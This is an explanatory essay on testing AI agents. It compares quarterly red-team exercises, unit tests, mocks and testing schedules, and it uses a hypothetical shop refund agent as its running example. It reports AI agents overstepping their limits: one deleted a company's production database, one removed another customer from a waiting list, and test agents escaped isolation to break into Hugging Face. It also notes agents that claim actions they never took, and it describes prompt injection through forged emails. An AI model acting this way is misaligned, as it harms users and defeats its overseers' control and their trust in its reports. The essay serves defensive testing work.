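# Quarterly red-team exercises for AI agents, compared with unit testing

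## What a quarterly red-team exercise is and how it differs from a unit test

A red-team exercise is a planned, time-limited attempt by people or programs to make a system fail or break its rules, so that its owners find the weakness before it does harm. The systems that need these exercises are increasingly AI agents, in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. In a quarterly exercise, a company attacks the whole agent and changes the conditions it works under, for instance by making a payment service fail halfway through a transaction.

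A unit test is much smaller than a red-team exercise. It automatically checks that one small piece of software gives the expected result for a chosen input. Developers run unit tests after every change, in seconds and at almost no cost, and they are the cheapest way to catch ordinary bugs. The two methods find different faults because of how an agent works.

### An agent at work

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, issues refunds of up to $200 without a person's approval, and keeps notes between sessions. This job is ordinary, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses a refund for a frustrated customer as one of its sample tasks.

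A customer emails a shop to say that a $45 kettle arrived cracked. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a database or move money by itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tools, keeps its memory and enforces its permissions. It gives the model the email, the shop's standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is a short structured request, to look up the order. The harness checks that the agent may use that tool, runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's next input. The order is genuine and eight days old, so the model produces a second call for a $45 refund. The harness compares the amount with the $200 limit, sends the request to the payment service and returns the confirmation. The model then writes a reply to the customer and a line for the notes file,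 and the loop ends. If the kettle had cost $260, the harness would have held the refund call until a member of staff approved it.

Each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake affects later steps. If the model misreads the order, the shop pays the wrong sum, and the error stays in the notes, which the agent treats as fact in next week's session. The same email can also lead to different actions on different days, because a model's output varies from run to run. The agent's statements are poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the refund agent, the outcome is in the payment ledger.

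### Unit tests, mocks and oracles

The $200 limit is an obvious candidate for a unit test. Programmers commonly write such a test in three steps, called arrange, act and assert. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found this pattern in 77% of Java unit tests. In the arrange step, the test creates an order for $260 and a mock, which is a scripted stand-in for an outside service or for the model. Here the mock replaces the real payment service, which might be slow or offline and would move real money. The mock gives the same answer every time and records each request. In the act step, the test calls the refund function with $260. In the assert step, it checks that the function refused and that the mock received no payment request. If a programmer later mistypes the limit as $2,000, the test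 fails at once and shows which function is at fault.

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test's outcome is right or wrong. Here, the oracle is the rule that no payment above $200 goes through without approval. Writing that rule required knowing both the input and the right answer in advance, which nobody does for much of an agent's work. A reply to an angry customer, for example, has thousands of acceptable forms. A developer can make the test exact again by replacing the model with a mock, but then the test covers only the harness, the sort of predictable code that already took most of the testing effort in the open-source projects that Hasan and colleagues examined.

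Now suppose a customer asks for $350 back, and the agent issues two refunds of $175. Each call is under the limit, the refund function works as intended, and every unit test passes, but the shop has paid out a sum that a person should have approved. The fault is in the sequence of calls. A programmer who had thought of this case could easily have written a unit test for the total refunded per order, and somebody should add one once the fault is discovered. The purpose of the red-team exercise is to discover such faults.

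Other tests fall between these two. An integration test checks that several real parts, such as the harness, the order database and a trial version of the payment service, work together. An evaluation gives the AI a task and grades the result, usually over several attempts because the output varies.

A benchmark evaluates models or agents on a standard set of tasks so that people can compare them under the same conditions. Hasan and colleagues warn that a good benchmark score does not guarantee stable behaviour when a tool fails or a user turns hostile. The tasks also stay the same whatever the agent does, whereas a red team tries a different attack when one fails.

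### From war games to AI

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, an early nineteenth-century tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as the red side. The National Security Agency extended the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it assigned red teams to work on the security of classified systems. According to WTOP (2026), the US standards agency NIST now defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems.

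Besides imitating enemies, red teams also came to be used to challenge their own side's assumptions. The US Department of Defense set up teams to do this after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because investigators had blamed the intelligence failure partly on not connecting what different people already knew.

Red-teaming differs from penetration testing, though people often confuse the two. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a particular computer system, usually with the defenders' knowledge, and it produces a list of technical weaknesses. A red team pursues a goal by any route its rules allow, which may include phoning a member of staff. It often gives the defenders no warning, so the exercise also tests whether they notice and how they respond. At the shop, a penetration tester would probe the web server and the payment interface, while a red team would try to get a refund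 it had no right to and time how long the shop took to find out.

AI companies took up the term "red-teaming" in earnest after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Within a year, the hackers' conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice has since narrowed to finding flaws in the model and leaves the software, people and procedures around it unexamined.

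*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) supports that complaint from the side of computer security. It reviews 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the AI papers reported planning with the system's owner beforehand or scanning for ordinary software weaknesses, and none of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Papers leave things out, so the gap in practice may be smaller. Still, a thief who wants the shop's money will use a weakness in either the model or the harness, so an exercise that covers only one of them is a poor simulation of a real attack.

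The two groups disagree about what red-teaming is. Sinha and colleagues define it as imitating an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues think computer security has made the practice too adversarial, and want the team to look for anything its own side did, or neglected to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. The wider definition is more useful for agents, because an agent can do serious damage without an adversary being involved.

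### Misled by an attacker, or overstepping alone

An attacker can easily reach the refund agent because it reads whatever customers send. They might email an ordinary complaint and follow it with a fake shop policy that requires the agent to approve the claim. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user or operator. It can work because the shop's real instructions and the forged ones both reach the model as text. Attackers can also talk to an agent directly. In an assessment described on Mondaq, testers first set the scope, prohibited actions and stop conditions, then turned a consumer assistant against its own backend using only its ordinary chat window.

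An agent can overstep without an attacker being involved. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to founder Jer Crane's account in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the agent was doing routine work in a test environment, encountered a mismatched credential, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that turned out to hold live data.

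The explanation rests on Crane's post and on text the agent produced afterwards, which is weak evidence of why it acted. The cloud provider, Railway, did confirm that its dashboard gave human users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the interface that programs used deleted data immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and given programs the same 48 hours. A unit test of the delete function would have passed, because the function deleted what the call specified.

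Smaller cases are closer to the refund agent's. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retells an Australian report about a man who asked his assistant if it could move him up a gym's waiting list. The assistant removed the customer ahead of him and then could not put that customer back.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test got around the restrictions that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and that OpenAI attributed the episode to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued their goal in ways their makers never intended. It is now out of date to say, as Sinha and colleagues did in 2025, that misaligned systems appear to pose very little risk outside artificial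 scenarios.

The refund agent oversteps when it splits $350 into two payments. It may also overstep when the payment service pays a customer but times out before confirming, and the agent pays again. A forged email won't reveal that second fault, so someone has to make the service time out. The distinction between an attack and a fault like this also matters after an incident, because staff must know whether to look for an intruder. It also affects classification, since US guidance of October 2026, summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, counts only uninstructed actions as "control incidents".

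### The playbook, the tabletop and the drill

An exercise can test the shop's staff as well as its software. An incident response playbook sets out the steps for detecting, containing, investigating, recovering from and reporting an incident, and names the people responsible for each. NIST's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), lists the people who may be involved, including the specialists who confirm an incident, lawyers, press officers and the executives who can order a shutdown. The shop's playbook would name who cuts off the agent's access to the payment service at two in the morning and who decides when the agent may start again.

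Containment needs particular thought for AI systems. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It advises owners to decide before deployment what they will do with the system in the meantime. The shop might let the agent keep drafting replies while staff issue every refund by hand.

Two common ways to rehearse a playbook are tabletop exercises and drills. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes a tabletop exercise as a facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario in an informal setting. People talk through what they would do without touching any systems, whereas in a drill they carry out the actions. *Exercise Descriptions*, from FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, defines a drill as a supervised activity that usually checks one specific function,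 and adds that the procedures must exist and the staff must know them beforehand.

That makes a tabletop exercise a sensible first step for an organization with a new playbook. Two managers may learn from it that each thought the other had authority to stop the agent. But staff would discover that the payment console password had expired only when they tried to log in at the start of a drill.

### One quarter's cycle

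For the refund agent, a quarter's work runs roughly as follows.

1. Schedule: the shop sets the dates and names the people who will take part.
2. Scope: it decides which tools, data and accounts the red team may touch, and what will make everyone stop.
3. Design: the team writes scenarios for both kinds of failure, such as a forged policy in an email and a payment service that times out, and states the forbidden outcome for each.
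4. Run: it tries each scenario several times on a copy of the agent that handles no real money.
5. Score: it counts forbidden outcomes from the ledger and the logs, whatever the agent's replies claim.
6. Drill: staff respond to one of the scenarios as if it were real, using the playbook.
7. Fix: every finding gets an owner and a deadline.
8. Retest: the team repeats the scenarios that succeeded against the agent, and developers turn them into regression tests, which they keep and rerun after every later change.

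## What unit tests establish about an agent and what they leave out

Unit tests should catch most faults in the shop's refund agent before a red team has the chance to find them. A developer who edits the refund function can learn within a minute whether it still refuses a $260 refund. A quarterly exercise can't give feedback that quickly, and a red team that spends its week on mistyped limits wastes the shop's money.

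### What unit tests do well

Unit tests run quickly because they replace real services and the model with mocks. A mocked payment service answers at once, and a mocked model costs nothing per word. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, recommend arranging tests in a pyramid, with many unit tests first, fewer integration tests next, and a few expensive tests of the whole agent last. Each layer starts only when everything below it has passed, so a broken date parser stops a release before anyone pays for a full conversation with the model.

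Unit tests are also repeatable. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, the most likely reason is that somebody changed the code. A failed unit test is much easier to diagnose than a failed test of the whole agent because it points to one function. If the agent tells a customer that her order does not exist, the cause could be an expired password, a bad database query, a garbled tool call or the model itself.

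Unit tests could catch many of the faults that occur in agents. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) classified 409 fixed bugs from five frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. General programming mistakes, such as an unhandled case or a wrong value in a variable, caused 52% of the bugs, and faults specific to agents caused 22%. The study deliberately excluded failures in which the code worked as intended but the model got the task wrong, so the 52% applies only to bugs in the frameworks' code.

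The best evidence for simple tests comes from outside AI. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems that store and process data across many machines. A unit test could reproduce 77% of them. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users, and 92% of those happened because the software mishandled a non-fatal error it had already detected. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some of the error handlers only wrote a line to a log, and others still contained a "TODO" note.

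In the refund agent, the code that runs when the payment service fails therefore needs tests at least as much as the code that runs when everything works.

### A mock in place of the model

To test the harness, a developer replaces the model with a mock that returns scripted responses. The harness sends the mock the email about the cracked kettle, and the mock returns a call for a $45 refund on the right order. The test shows that, given this call, the harness checks the limit, pays the customer and records the payment.

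The test doesn't show whether the real model would make that call. The developer wrote the mock's answer, so any good judgement in the test is the developer's own. Suppose the email also contains a forged shop policy. The test still passes, because the mock returns the same $45 call whatever the email contains.

A mock also stays the same when the model changes. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined home assistant that turns on the lights when its owner says it is too dark to read. After an unannounced update to the model, the assistant sometimes responds to the same words by asking whether the owner would like a lamp on. Every test with a mocked model would still pass. After a similar update, the refund agent could start paying claims for which it used to request a photograph.

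Mocking is useful because a developer who wants to know how the harness handles a $260 request has to be able to produce that request on demand, but the result is not evidence about the agent.

### Answers that nobody can write in advance

Many different replies to an angry customer can be right, so developers who test them usually use a loose check, such as requiring only that the reply contain "$45". The reply "We cannot refund your $45" would also pass that check. About 16% of the framework tests and 22% of the application tests that Hasan and colleagues read by hand included a loose check of this kind.

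A second model can also judge the reply against written criteria. Hasan and colleagues found this method in about 1% of application tests and in none of the framework tests they sampled. They give several likely reasons. The judge has to read the whole context as well as the reply, which roughly doubles the text the developer pays for. They cite a cost of nearly $79 per thousand evaluations when the judge is a top reasoning model. Judges also vary from run to run and tend to favour long answers or their own. Such tests can be well worth having, but they lack the speed, low price and repeatability that make unit tests attractive.

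Assertions work worst when a wrong result looks right. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,037 bug reports from four popular agent projects and identified 255 bugs that appear only when the harness mishandles a particular reply from the model. The largest group, 108 bugs, were silent errors, in which the agent produced a fluent answer and no warning appeared, but the result was wrong. In one report, a coding agent said it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic, but the user had never given it access to those tools and the harness had no record of the calls.

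An assertion on that agent's text would have passed, but one on the tool log would have failed. The shop can check its payment ledger in the same way, but somebody has to decide what the ledger should show. If a customer complains five weeks after delivery about a kettle that works but leaks a little, the shop's policy may not settle the matter, and then there is no right answer to put in the test.

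### A $150 refund paid twice

Parts that each pass their own tests can still fail together. The shop's developers have written tests for the $200 limit and for timeouts, and both pass. Payment services sometimes fail to respond, so the harness resends a refund request if no reply arrives within ten seconds. In the timeout test, the mock times out on the first request and confirms the second. The assertions check that the harness sent two requests and recorded one successful refund.

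A customer reports that a $150 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent requests a refund and the payment service pays it, but the network drops the confirmation before it reaches the agent.

| | In the unit test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| First request for $150 | The mock times out and pays nothing | The service pays $150 and the reply is lost |
| What reaches the harness | A timeout | A timeout |
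| Second request for $150 | The mock confirms a refund | The service pays another $150 and confirms it |
| What the harness records | One refund | One refund |
| What the customer has received | One refund, on paper | $300 |

The $200 limit does not help, because the harness checks each request separately and each is for $150. The retry code passes its test, but the developer wrongly assumed that a timeout meant no money had moved. The mock was built on the same assumption, so the test could not expose the error. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of agents that repeat actions by accident, opens its list of reliability rules for agents with the point that, after a timeout or a dropped connection, the action may already have taken effect.

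An integration test or a unit test with a better mock would have caught the double refund if anyone had thought of the case. For the integration test, the developer would connect the harness to a test version of the payment service, make the service issue the refund without replying, and count the refunds in the ledger. For the unit test, the mock would only need to add $150 to a fake ledger before timing out. Both tests are easy to write for a programmer who knows what to look for, but a tester who cuts connections at awkward moments can find the same fault without having predicted it.

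The usual fix is an idempotency key, a label that the harness attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment service returns the result of the first without paying again. This works only if the service honours the key and the sender reuses it. One tool in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* publishes posts to four social networks, only one of which honours the key. On another, a new post can take up to three minutes to appear in the list, so an agent that checks before trying again could look too soon, find nothing and post twice. If the shop's ledger lagged in the same way, checking first would not prevent a second refund.

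Failures of this kind were common long before AI agents. Yuan and colleagues found that 77% of the failures they studied needed more than one event to trigger them, and in 88% of those, the order of the events mattered. A unit test could also reproduce 77% of the failures, but the two figures match by coincidence. In one case, a user uploaded a file and then added to it, and then an operator started another storage machine. Each step was routine, but together they stopped the system from making the second copy that protects the file from loss.

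Agents add a new source of combinations, because the model determines what the harness receives. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent whose model wrote a description of a change and put backticks around some of the words. The harness passed the text to the computer's command line, where backticks mark a command to run, and part of the description was lost. The model's text was acceptable, and a test of the harness using text without backticks would have passed. In another case, the harness shortened a long conversation to a summary that omitted the files the agent had already edited, and the agent made a new plan as if it had just started. A refund agent could pay the same refund twice if its summary left out the first payment.

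### One pass from a system that varies

So far the harness has done the retrying. If its second attempt also times out, it will probably report the failure to the model, which then decides whether to call the refund tool again.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested models on decisions like this one, using four artificial software-engineering tasks. Because a model cannot tell after a timeout whether its first call took effect, Liu and colleagues replayed each decision in every situation consistent with what the model had seen and checked for duplicated and missing actions. The correct move was to reuse the original key, but the tool's description also mentioned an extra key, and the wording of that description varied. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described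 as a "Candidate recovery key". Further phrasings of each type gave 113 of 120 and 27 of 120, respectively. Two other models in the same family, Sol and Terra, reused the original key in all 40 decisions.

This is a small experiment on artificial tasks, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss. Few developers would expect to need a payment test after rewording a description. A mocked model would return whichever key the developer had scripted, under either wording. Even a test with the real model could mislead, because a developer who ran one of the "Candidate recovery key" cases would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing the right behaviour and testing no further. A shop that replaced Terra with Luna could also change how its agent retries payments with no change to the harness.

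The same arithmetic applies to rarer faults. If the agent mishandles one refund in twenty, a single run of the test has a 95% chance of passing. Developers can reduce the variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Hasan and colleagues cite evidence that some variation remains even then, and fewer than 1% of the tests in their samples controlled such settings. If the agent runs at a higher temperature in use, a test at a lower temperature also doesn't measure the agent as customers will use it.

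Sometimes a better design removes the problem. The harness could build the key from the order number and the item, so that the model never chooses one. An ordinary unit test can then cover the predictable code that builds the key. The developers would still have to allow a legitimate second refund on the same item, such as a late partial payment for a missing part.

### What developers test in practice

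The Hasan study gives the broadest picture of where testing effort goes, covering 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built on them, with about 127,000 test functions in total. The researchers drew a random sample from each group, 759 functions in all, and recorded by hand which part of the agent each function tested. They report that over 70% of testing effort goes to deterministic parts, such as tools and workflows, which behave the same way every time. In the detailed counts, the four most-tested component types account for 65% of the framework tests and 75.6% of the application tests. Planning by the model accounts for about 5% in both groups, and prompts, the written instructions given to the model, account for about 1%.

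In older machine-learning projects, tests of the model took up 24% to 30% of the effort. Some of the shift makes sense, because an agent contains far more ordinary code than those projects did and developers test what they can control. The 1% for prompts is harder to defend, because a prompt is part of the program, people edit it often, and a model update can break it even when nobody has changed it.

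Hasan and colleagues counted only Python functions in files named as tests, so they could have missed evaluations that developers keep elsewhere. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked more widely, reviewing the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. Of these, 137 (87.3%) had conventional tests and 95 (60.5%) had tests of security or safety boundaries, such as a check that a browsing agent cannot open a forbidden site. About half (78) had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or exercise resembling red-teaming. Only 8 projects (5.1%) had tests specifically for prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) or other adversarial input.

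These figures count projects that have a given kind of test, regardless of its quality, so they probably overstate real protection. But companies may test their private agents more carefully than volunteers test open-source ones, and the sample leans towards coding and browsing agents. Still, 5.1% is very low for software that reads text from strangers and acts on it.

Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the 157 projects had several routes to similar powers, which raises the risk that a control on one route is missing from another. The shop's $200 test, for example, covers the refund tool that the agent calls, but if the agent can also reach a bulk-refund page meant for staff, the limit may not apply there.

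*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly 10 large, widely used agents are tested. The researchers traced which lines of each agent's harness depend on the model's output, because those lines turn text into action. On average, the existing tests ran 44% of those lines. The researchers then planted small faults in that code, a technique known as mutation testing, and the tests caught 34% of the faults.

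A test can run faulty code without detecting the fault. Suppose a shop's harness holds any refund greater than $200, and a planted fault changes this to $200 or more. A test with a $260 refund runs the altered line and still passes, because both versions hold that refund. Only a test with a refund of exactly $200 reveals the difference. In the ten agents, about 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. About another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but no test failed.

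Xiong and colleagues examined 700 points where the harness chooses what to do based on the model's output. Tests covered every outcome at half of the choices that enforce a policy, such as the $200 limit, but at 18% of those that handle error recovery, such as the retry. Error handling is still among the least tested parts of these agents, twelve years after Yuan and colleagues showed how much damage it can do when untested.

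Zhang and colleagues found a related gap in testing in the five frameworks. The layer connecting the framework to the model had the most bugs, a quarter of the total, yet developers added a test to only 47% of the fixes there, compared with 66% in the layer that coordinates agents and their tasks.

### How much better unit tests can get

Results for the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues measured varied widely around the averages. The tests for RD-Agent, a research tool, ran 5% of the lines that depend on the model and caught 4% of the planted faults. The tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, ran 93% and caught 71%. Both projects could use the same method, so most of the difference must come from how people used it.

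Kimi Code's advantage comes from its mocks. All ten projects use mocks extensively, but realistic ones are surprisingly hard to build. For example, a scripted refund call needs every field that a real one has. It must refer to an order that the agent has already looked up, and the payment result must be labelled as the answer to that call. If any of this is wrong, the harness rejects the call early and the test never reaches the code it was meant to check. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that produce valid model replies, tool results and sequences of both. The developers of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, built much of this separately for each test, and their tests ran 57% of the relevant lines.

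Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write such tests. Before it builds a mock, it looks up what each part of the harness requires from the others. On recent versions of the agents, its tests found 122 real bugs, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper appeared. The model cost about $82, or 67 cents per bug, though people also had to inspect every failure.

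One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The program removes passwords and other secrets before it saves a record of what the agent did, but it missed any secret stored in a list inside another list. The generated test placed a fake credential there, saved the record and checked the file, which still contained the credential. The developers have since fixed the bug. A red team working from outside might have taken days to reach it, or might never have tried.

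HarnessTester did much worse on old bugs. The researchers gave it 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and told it which functions to examine, without describing the faults. Its tests exposed 43 of them, or 17%, while the better of two general-purpose test generators exposed 2. All three tools used the same small, cheap language model, so a stronger one would probably find more. Still, the low detection rate, even with the right functions identified, is a reason not to treat generated tests as complete.

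Another improvement, which Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services call structural testing, brings the real model back into automated tests. The agent records a trace, a log of each call to the model and each use of a tool, and the assertions check the trace instead of the wording of the reply. In one test of an assistant for drivers, a mock supplied the model's opening turns, and the real model took over when the driver asked for winter tyres. The test passed if the trace showed that the agent had listed the free appointments and booked the right one. Because the assertions ignore wording, the same test can run in German or Chinese with only the customer's lines translated.

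The shop could do the same with its forged policy by sending the email to the real model and asserting that the trace contains no refund call. That turns a vague question about the agent's judgement into a yes-or-no check, although the result can still differ between runs.

Kohl and colleagues report that structural tests made failures quicker to diagnose and tests easier to reuse, but they did not measure either benefit against a project without such tests. They also wrote their published code for a platform that Amazon sells. They sensibly warn that a developer who mocks every component learns very little about how the components work together.

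### Poor practice and the limits of the method

Many gaps in agents' tests exist because nobody wrote the tests, and developers could fill them without waiting for a red team. They could test their error handling, rerun a set of sample emails whenever a prompt or model changes, include a few known injection attacks in that set, and add a test with every fix. Kimi Code's results show that a project's tests can cover nearly all the code that depends on the model.

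Unit tests leave other gaps even when developers are diligent. Tests with a mocked model can't show what the real one will do, and assertions can only check answers that someone has already worked out. Even full coverage can leave sequences of calls untested, because it counts the lines that ran, not the orders in which they can run. An agent with ten tools can make 1,000 different sequences of three calls and 100,000 of five, and the amounts, the customers and when a connection drops can also vary. Developers can test only a small fraction of these cases, and they will naturally choose ones they have thought of.

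The double refund falls between the two groups. A better mock would have exposed it, but more tests built on the developers' mistaken idea of a timeout would also have passed. The systems that Yuan and colleagues studied had already been tested with unit tests, randomly injected errors and automatic bug-finding tools. Users still ran into the failures, even though a unit test could reproduce most of them once somebody knew what had happened.

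## How often to run the exercise and what should trigger an extra one

Running the exercise every three months is a convention. It fits a company's planning calendar and matches an older rule in payment security, but nobody seems to have shown that it protects AI agents better than running it every month or every six months. A company can still choose a sensible schedule by estimating how long a flaw is likely to last, and by testing again after any significant change to the agent.

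### What the published advice recommends

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* recommends testing high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones twice a year, with extra tests after a significant change such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. Microsoft calls this a "reasonable starting cadence" and gives no data to support it. Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, recommends monthly exercises for high-risk systems and quarterly ones for the rest. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends automated scans on every deployment and on a schedule, plus regular human-led exercises. AWS tells owners to choose the interval based on each agent's risk.

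The refund agent moves money and reads email from strangers, so most people would call it high-risk. Under Microsoft's advice, it would then get four exercises a year, and under Scale AI's, twelve. In *How often should enterprises red team their AI agents?*, an answer on the website of the security vendor Akto, Harry (2026) prefers one or two deep manual exercises a year, with automated tests on every deployment and extra tests after changes.

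The firmest rule on quarterly testing comes from AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The July 2026 version, reproduced with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, calls for adversarial testing at least quarterly and for outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a certificate lasts twelve months, but the holder must repeat the technical testing every three months to keep it valid.

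All these organisations profit from testing or from the platforms that need it. In its guidance, Microsoft promotes its Foundry Control Plane for scheduling the tests, and AWS promotes its Security Agent for running them. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed, which gives them a reason to test properly. The advice may still be good, but agreement among sellers is weak evidence for any particular testing interval.

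### Older rules and the missing evidence

The closest precedent is PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that accept payment cards. It requires vulnerability scans, automated searches for known weaknesses, at least once every three months. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, explains in *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"* that scans may be at most 90 days apart and that businesses must also scan after every significant change.

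A red-team exercise is much more work than a scan. Young's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* distinguishes even a penetration test from a scan, because the tester tries to exploit the weaknesses. PCI DSS requires penetration tests only once or twice a year, depending on the business, according to Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview*. The advice to run quarterly red-team exercises on AI agents therefore means doing a labour-intensive test as often as a scan. The quarterly interval may have come from PCI DSS, but that is a guess.

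Banks follow a slower timetable for their most thorough tests. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires most financial firms to test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Selected firms must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though supervisors can ask for it more or less often. In this test, testers imitate likely attackers against live systems.

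Threat-led tests are run far apart because each one takes a long time. Gathering intelligence on likely attackers takes about four weeks, and the active attack should last at least twelve, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). Together they take about sixteen weeks or more, but a quarter has only thirteen, so a company that runs an exercise every quarter has to accept a shallower one.

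None of these rules is based on published evidence that its interval works best. *Penetration Testing and Legacy Systems* (2024) reports a security firm's view that no single formula determines how often to run penetration tests, and that the frequency depends on the company's size, its resources, the scope of the test and the law. On AI agents, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, says in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) that no large long-term study has compared incident rates under detailed technical frameworks with those under general governance. There also seems to be no study comparing companies that test agents monthly with those that test them quarterly.

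### How long a flaw survives

Without such a study, some simple arithmetic helps. Let T be the number of weeks between exercises and d the chance that one exercise finds a given flaw. If the flaw is equally likely to appear at any time, it waits T/2 weeks on average for the next exercise. Each exercise that misses it adds another T weeks, and the average number of misses before a find is (1 − d)/d. So:

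average survival = T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

A quarterly exercise with a 60% chance of finding the flaw takes an average of 15.2 weeks to find it, made up of 6.5 weeks waiting for the next exercise and 8.7 weeks added by misses. Better testers who raise the chance to 90% would cut the average to 7.9 weeks. A monthly exercise with a 30% chance averages 12.3 weeks, so a quarterly exercise finds the flaw sooner only if its detection chance is above about 69%.

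A fairer comparison holds the budget constant. Suppose the shop can pay for twelve weeks of testing a year, and each week has a 30% chance of finding the flaw. If it runs twelve monthly exercises of one week each, the flaw survives an average of 12.3 weeks, as before. If it runs four exercises of three weeks each, every exercise has a 66% chance of finding the flaw, and the average survival is 13.3 weeks. This small difference would disappear if testers did slightly better in their second and third weeks because they knew the system better. Monthly exercises also require setting up the test environment and briefing staff twelve times a year. On these numbers, the shop gains more from better testing than from changing the schedule.

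The formula assumes that each exercise has a fresh, independent chance of finding the flaw. That assumption fails when the team reuses its attacks. Suppose the same set of attacks reliably exposes 60% of flaws and never exposes the others. The first exercise finds that 60%, after an average of 6.5 weeks, and repeating the set never finds the remaining 40%. In practice, repeating an attack can expose a flaw it missed before, because the model's output varies and an attack that failed in March may succeed in June. Microsoft recommends running the original attacks alongside any developed since the last test. Recurring public attack competitions are one source of new attacks.

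Using the average chance of discovery also understates how long flaws survive when some are harder to find than others. If an exercise has a 90% chance of finding each flaw in one half and a 30% chance of finding each flaw in the other, the average chance is still 60%. But under a quarterly schedule, average survival is 22.4 weeks instead of 15.2, because the hard flaws last about 37 weeks on average. These survival times only run until discovery. If fixing a flaw takes another six weeks, each time is six weeks longer.

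Few studies have measured how reliably a test finds a flaw. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), researchers sent AI attackers against the same vulnerable target 400 times. Attackers using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of runs, and those using Claude in 61%. Part of the gap arose because the test software didn't retry when the Claude service was overloaded. The target was known to be vulnerable, so these rates are probably higher than a team would get when searching an unfamiliar agent. The results show that the chance of finding a flaw depends on the attacker and the test equipment as well as on the flaw.

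### When the agent changes faster than the calendar

The strongest argument against quarterly testing is that the agent may change within the quarter. If developers edit its instructions every two weeks, a quarterly exercise tests about one version in six. ZioSec's *Response to Consultation* warns that an agent can "silently become a different system" when its model, prompt, tools or data change. ZioSec sells agent testing, but the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, makes the same basic point. Its October 2026 report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), notes that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain tools or receive new prompts.

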